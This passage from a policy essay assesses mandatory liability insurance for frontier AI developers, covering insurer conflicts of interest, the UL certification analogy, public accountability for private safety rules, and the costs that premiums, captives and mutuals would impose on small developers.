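This improves on letting developers hire their own auditors, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. Developers would still choose their insurer, and a lenient insurer could win their business now and pay the resulting claims years later. Trout notes a suggestion that underwriters may underprice risks whose claims take a long time to appear, leaving the consequences to their successors. Weil's incentive should therefore work best for harms that lead to claims quickly.

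Weil also explains that UL's marks can be trusted even though manufacturers pay for the tests, because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt and so want honest testing. Frontier AI could harm people who never chose to use it. This contrast is useful but too sharp, since a fire can spread to the neighbors, and residents of nursing homes did not choose the Omega sprinklers above them. City inspectors helped protect such people by looking for UL's label, which suggests that AI verification may need a public enforcer even if insurers pay for it.

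The government would need some expertise under Weil's plan as well. It can't choose between a minimum of $500 million and one of $20 billion without estimating how much harm a model could do. Someone would also have to recognize a false risk assessment before an insurer could be punished for it.

### Accountability and small developers

Allen's CSIS paper raises the objection that insurers could end up making safety rules that no voter can influence. Insurers need not consider any interest beyond their own losses, and state regulators generally don't tell them which risks to cover. Allen replies that federal rules are often politically impossible, or obsolete by the time they pass. That is a fair defense of using insurers where government does nothing, but it doesn't give people a way to challenge a bad private rule. Requiring insurers to publish their rules and allow appeals would address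 part of the problem.

Private rules can also weaken the case for building public expertise. Trout acknowledges this concern but argues that private rules and public expertise can support each other. In nuclear power, for example, INPO once forced out a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer by leaking damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, relying on the commission's power to revoke the plant's license.

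Mandatory insurance would also give insurers power over who can develop AI. A company with $20 million in annual revenue could not pay a $30 million premium, however careful it was. Weil thinks that the industry can afford insurance, since it raises tens of billions of dollars for computing, and that a developer priced out by the risk it creates should slow down or change direction. This is reasonable if the premium reflects the company's own risk. But insurers charge more when they are uncertain, and a small developer with a short record may look riskier than it is.

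Allowing captives would make this worse. The largest developers could insure themselves, while smaller competitors would have to find cover that the market might not offer. Trout would ban captives partly for this reason. He also suggests that if the requirement reached smaller developers, the amount of cover could depend on the scale of their activity.

A mutual has a version of this problem too, because its policyholders elect its board. If cover is compulsory and only one mutual sells it, the leading developers could set safety conditions that smaller competitors can't afford to meet. The New England mill mutuals also turned away factories that did not meet their standards, but the owners of those factories could still buy insurance from a stock company or operate uninsured.
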